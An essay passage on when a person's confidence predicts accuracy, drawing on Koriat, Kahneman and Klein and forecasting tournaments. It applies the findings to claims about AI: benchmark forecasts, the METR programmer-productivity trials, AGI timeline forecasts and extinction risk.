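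The most direct contrast with Tetlock's experts comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US government, in which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led a team called the Good Judgment Project. The team's non-specialist "Superforecasters" far outpaced the competition, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Getting It Righter*. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) covers three years of the tournament, in which thousands of people forecast hundreds of events. It reports that the forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy, and that both rose at about the same rate as news came in. Oskamp's readers, by contrast, had gained confidence but almost no accuracy.

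The researchers had designed the tournament's questions, its discussions and the way they collected forecasts to improve the results. The tournament is therefore evidence that confidence can match accuracy on difficult political questions, but not that pundits' confidence usually matches their accuracy.

In other settings confidence has barely predicted accuracy. In a survey that Plous and Philip Zimbardo published in 1984, 3,500 readers of *Psychology Today* read ten descriptions of policies and military actions, with the countries' names removed, and judged whether each was American or Soviet. They were right 4.9 times out of ten on average, while guessing would have averaged five. The average correlation between a reader's confidence and accuracy was .08.

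### Why confidence usually works, and when it misleads

Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, offers an explanation for why confidence predicts accuracy in some cases and not in others. A person answering a question with two possible answers calls to mind a few considerations, which may be facts, associations or hunches, and picks the answer that most of them support. Confidence reflects how consistently the considerations support that answer, so it is in effect an estimate of how likely the person is to give the same answer if asked again.

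People with similar experience draw on much the same stock of considerations. Suppose 70% of the stock for some question favours answer A, and each person draws seven considerations at random and chooses the answer that most of them favour. About 87% of people will choose A. About 33% will draw six or seven considerations that favour A, and will feel sure of it, but only 0.4% will draw six or seven that favour B. Nearly everyone who chooses B will have drawn only four or five considerations that favour it, so people who choose B should feel less sure than those who choose A, whether or not A is correct.

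Koriat tested the prediction by asking 41 people 105 general-knowledge questions, deliberately including many deceptive ones. Confidence averaged 71% for majority answers and 65% for minority answers. On questions that most people got right, the correlation between a person's confidence and accuracy averaged .47. On questions that most people got wrong, it averaged −.24, meaning that people tended to be surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones. The same reversal appeared when people compared line lengths and guessed the meanings of words in unfamiliar languages.

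The theory also suggests that people are overconfident partly because they take the consistency of their considerations as a sign that they are right, even though consistent considerations can be wrong. On a subset of 36 questions, confidence exceeded accuracy by 12.4 points but exceeded the proportion of other people who gave the same answer by only 6.8 points.

Koriat's account supports Kahneman on what causes confidence, since agreement among considerations is close to what Kahneman meant by coherence. But it counts against the strong reading of his claim, because those considerations come from experience of the world and favour the truth more often than not. A deceptive question, however, will also mislead other people who draw on the same considerations, so asking more people will produce more agreement without making the answer more likely to be right.

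The superpower survey probably contained some questions that most readers got right and some that most got wrong. Three-quarters of readers correctly named the United States as the country behind the Bay of Pigs invasion. The average score was only 4.9, so most readers must have been wrong about some of the other items, and on those the surest readers may well have been the most mistaken. Koriat's own evidence comes mainly from questions that people answer quickly, but an expert who spends weeks on a forecast may look for considerations that don't readily come to mind.

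### Listing reasons against

If confidence depends on which considerations come to mind, deliberately searching for contrary ones should make it more accurate. Koriat and colleagues tested this in 1980. In their first experiment, people answered ten general-knowledge questions in the usual way, then ten more after writing down every reason they could find for and against each of the two possible answers. Their calibration improved markedly, and the remaining overconfidence was mostly in answers they rated at least 90% likely to be right.

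To test whether participants in the first experiment had improved simply by thinking harder, the researchers asked 200 other people to choose an answer, write down one or two reasons, and then state their confidence. Those who wrote a reason supporting their answer were as overconfident as before, presumably because they already had such reasons in mind. Those who wrote a reason against it became significantly better calibrated, though the improvement was smaller than in the first experiment. The questions in both experiments came from an older quiz of the kind that Gigerenzer criticised, so the size of the benefit might differ on a fairer sample of questions.

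People found contrary reasons hard to produce. Of the 66 people asked for them, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons instead. A third group wrote one reason on each side, and its calibration improved only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. This group's contrary reasons often merely qualified the supporting ones.

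## When to trust a confident expert, and what that means for claims about AI

People who list reasons against their own view can make their confidence more accurate, but a listener rarely knows whether an expert has done so. Kahneman and Gary Klein spent several years working out what a listener could check instead. Kahneman had made his career studying errors of judgment, while Klein studied professionals whose quick decisions turned out well. They expected to disagree about a great deal, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on when a professional's intuition deserves trust and why the professional's own confidence isn't enough to show that it does.

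### Intuition as recognition

Klein's best-known subjects were fire crew commanders. Under time pressure, they usually considered only one option, though Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare two at most. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plausible action, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. Other researchers studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. The nurses couldn't at first explain how, but the researchers took them through particular cases and identified the signs they had been using. A few of these signs were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

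Herbert Simon, who had studied chess masters, held that such intuition is simply recognition, and Kahneman and Klein adopted his view. Something in the situation brings a stored pattern to mind, and the pattern supplies the answer. A nurse sees that a baby is ill much as she sees that a friend is tired. For intuition to work this way, the environment must offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the person must have learned them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

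Firefighting and caring for sick babies meet both conditions. Stock picking fails the first, because if public information reliably showed that a share would rise, buyers would already have bid up its price. Stock pickers therefore have no reliable cues to learn from experience. A cue can be valid without making the outcome certain. Skilled poker players lose many hands, but playing well reliably improves their odds.

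People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The paper retells the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had an intuition that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

Kahneman and Klein called long-term political forecasting "simply impossible" and grouped it with stock picking. They relied on Tetlock's finding that experts forecast no better than newspaper readers, and asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Their conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Tetlock had shown only that expertise didn't help, not that nothing could. His later tournament found people who were skilled at forecasting political events over shorter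 periods. The validity of an environment therefore depends on the question and the time span as well as the field.

### Skill at one task and not at another

A professional may have skill at some tasks and none at others. Kahneman and Klein called this fractionated expertise and considered it the norm. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. A financial analyst may be able to tell whether a firm will do well, but not whether its shares are underpriced.

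Kahneman thought the illusion of validity arises partly because professionals carry confidence over from one kind of judgment to another. They get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, and their success at these makes them confident about long-term ones, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to this. Engineers and weather forecasters tend to decline questions outside their own area, perhaps because they find out about their mistakes and suffer for them.

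Kahneman and Klein still disagreed about how far to trust intuition when validity is moderate. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that most business situations fall short of high validity but have enough structure for an executive's intuition to be worth hearing. Kahneman would trust intuition only on problems much like those the expert had faced many times. He also wanted checklists most where validity is low, because they might restrain overconfidence. Klein replied that checklists help least in ambiguous situations, because it takes expertise to judge whether an item applies. He also worried that precautions against error can get in the way of insight.

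This disagreement matters for AI because so much about it is new. On Kahneman's view, a researcher's gut feeling about systems nobody has built yet deserves very little weight. Klein would treat it as a data point that people should examine before acting on it.

### Next year's test scores

Among common claims about AI, a forecast of next year's benchmark score comes closest to passing the test. A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing models. Forecasters can use past scores and the resources going into new models as cues, and within a year they get feedback as a number that is hard to dispute. People who build models also have an advantage, since they may know what the next ones can do.

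Over three years, forecasting was much harder. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
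|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 2.3% for something that happens scores 0.95, and one of 8.6% scores 0.84. Someone who had no idea and said 50% would have scored 0.25. The sceptics were confident and wrong, but the four results are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because the same rapid progress in language models led to them all.

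The experts' knowledge helped them on these questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The median expert forecast 0.60 million tonnes and the median superforecaster 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. So a listener couldn't have corrected their forecasts simply by assuming that forecasters underrate new technology.

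Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that forecasts for 2025 erred in the other direction, with some overshooting. It also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. Some of these forecasts may therefore reflect the forecaster's general story about AI as much as the trend on a particular test.

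The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) announced a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy to make predictions roughly every month. This will give them more practice, and if the questions resolve quickly, they will also get the regular feedback that most AI experts have lacked.

### Programmers' estimates of their own speed

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether programmers can judge if AI makes them faster. They ran the study for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI.

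The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. Economists had predicted that it would cut the developers' time by 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%.

This result fits the idea of fractionated expertise well. The developers were highly skilled at programming, but in ordinary work they never do the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so they had no feedback on the comparison they were asked to make. The trial was small, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% slower, but the developers' estimate differed from the measured result by about 40 percentage points.

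A sceptic who took the trial as lasting proof that AI doesn't help programmers would have been overconfident too. METR (2026) ran a second trial with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. The experiment no longer worked properly because too many developers had come to depend on AI. Between 30 and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the true savings were probably larger.

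Self-reported gains remain much larger. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. The first trial may have taught them caution, but METR could not rule out that they had overcorrected, or that AI helps less with the kind of work they do.

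### When AI will replace AI researchers

A much bolder claim gives a date by which AI could replace the best human AI researchers. Forecasters have some cues, such as how long a programming task AI can complete and how much faster AI laboratories are working, and people who build models see these first. But the event has never happened, so nobody has practised predicting when it will, and feedback will come only once. Experience building models therefore helps people interpret the cues, but helps them much less in predicting a date.

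The best-documented forecasts come from the group behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. That was the group's most likely year, but their median estimates were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland each thought there was an even chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have arrived. By AGI they mean AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

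| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

Lifland's forecast was once three decades later than Kokotajlo's, and in 2022 he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU. During 2025 both men moved their forecasts later. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the scenario's first year and found that measured progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

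*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and wrote that better models and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident".

Less than three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.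 They now all think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

The group's extra confidence in August was no sign that its forecast would hold up, although good forecasters do change their minds when the evidence changes, and this group makes itself unusually easy to check. The new forecast also relies heavily on one report. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

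Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. At least two of the methods rely on data about Anthropic, so their results, like those of the correlated aptitude tests, could agree partly because they share a source.

Researchers also disagree about what the cues can predict. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. Most evidence of AI improving itself comes from tasks with easily checked answers. In their own early tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. If they are right, a steep trend on well-defined tasks is a good cue that AI will keep improving at such tasks, but a poor cue that it will replace researchers.

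The result from one round of rejected papers may not hold for next year's models, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that human and organisational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. That is a long-range social forecast, and they have had no more practice making such forecasts and getting feedback on them than their opponents have.

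### The chance of human extinction

Claims about extinction fail the test most clearly. Experiments on how models behave provide some evidence, but there is no set of past cases linking such behaviour to extinction. Forecasters also get almost no useful feedback, because nobody will be left to score the forecasts if humanity dies out, and survival is only weak evidence about who was right. If one person puts the chance of extinction in the next decade at 10% and another at 0.1%, survival raises the odds that the second person was right rather than the first by a factor of only 0.999/0.9, or 1.11.

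In its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks such as extinction. Their records so far therefore give no reason to trust either the worried or the unworried more. Skill at building AI models helps someone judge whether a particular safety method would work, which bears on the risk, but building them doesn't give practice at estimating the probability of extinction.

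Some warnings contain parts that a listener can check sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, with a potential takeover by AI within six to twelve months. Listeners should be able to tell within a year whether the rapid progress has come. If it hasn't, this argument for an early takeover loses a premise, but even if it has, the claim that rapid progress leads to takeover will still need separate evidence.

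None of this makes extinction unlikely, because nobody has the experience to justify a confident estimate, whether it is 0.1% or 50%.

### Arguments, models and shows of confidence

A person's bad reasons for feeling sure don't justify dismissing their claim. Kahneman and Klein's test applies to intuitions, where a listener has little to examine except the judge's history. An argument or a statistical model has steps and assumptions that others can check, and it may be sound whatever its author feels.

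Kahneman and Klein's own paper gives a reason to take simple models seriously. It cites a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgments with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Rules have an advantage when cues are weak because they use those cues consistently. Similarly, individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a rule that simply extended the current trend.

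But a rule of this kind needs many similar cases and fairly stable conditions, and neither exists for the replacement of human researchers by AI. Intuition can also enter a model through its inputs. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the task length AI must handle before it can automate coding from three years of human work to one, because a new model had impressed him. He and his colleagues disclosed the change, so readers can try the old number.

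People who sound confident in public may not feel confident. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that organisations tend to select leaders for overconfidence, and that people expect leaders to be decisive and penalise those who hesitate. Klein added that senior executives are good at making others feel confident in their judgment, even when it has no strong basis. The head of an AI company who is raising money has a motive to sound certain about what is coming. So does a campaigner who wants development stopped, or a critic known for calling AI overrated. Kahneman's theory of where confidence comes from doesn't explain feigned confidence, which a listener usually can't tell from the real feeling. In either case, the speaker's record and reasons are a better guide than how confident they sound.

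### What to ask

Faced with a confident claim about AI, a listener can ask:

- **What exactly is the prediction, by when, and how likely?** Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that it was unclear what probability Anthropic attached to its forecast, which makes the forecast hard to score.
- **How have this person's earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out?** Success at building models, or at forecasting something else, is a weaker substitute.
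- **Would they have found out if they were wrong?** The developers in METR's trial would not have.
- **Where does each number come from, and do the sources share an origin?** Kahneman wanted both questions on any checklist for a major decision.
- **What would they lose by sounding less sure?**

Klein's premortem is a way to put similar pressure on one's own plans. Before adopting a plan, a team imagines that it has failed disastrously. Everyone spends two minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading them out, beginning with the leader. People in Koriat's experiment struggled to think of reasons against an answer they had chosen. The premortem makes this easier by treating the failure as a fact, and it lets people show how clever they are by finding problems instead of defending the plan. Kahneman and Klein support it with research in which people thought of more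 criticisms once they were told that an outcome was certain, but this doesn't show that the premortem improves decisions. Kahneman guessed that it would usually lead a team to adjust a plan rather than abandon it.

The same exercise works on a forecast. Someone sure that AI will replace the researchers who build it in 2027 can imagine that it is 2030 and people are still doing the work, then write down why. Someone sure that it won't can imagine that it happened in spring 2027 and explain what they missed.
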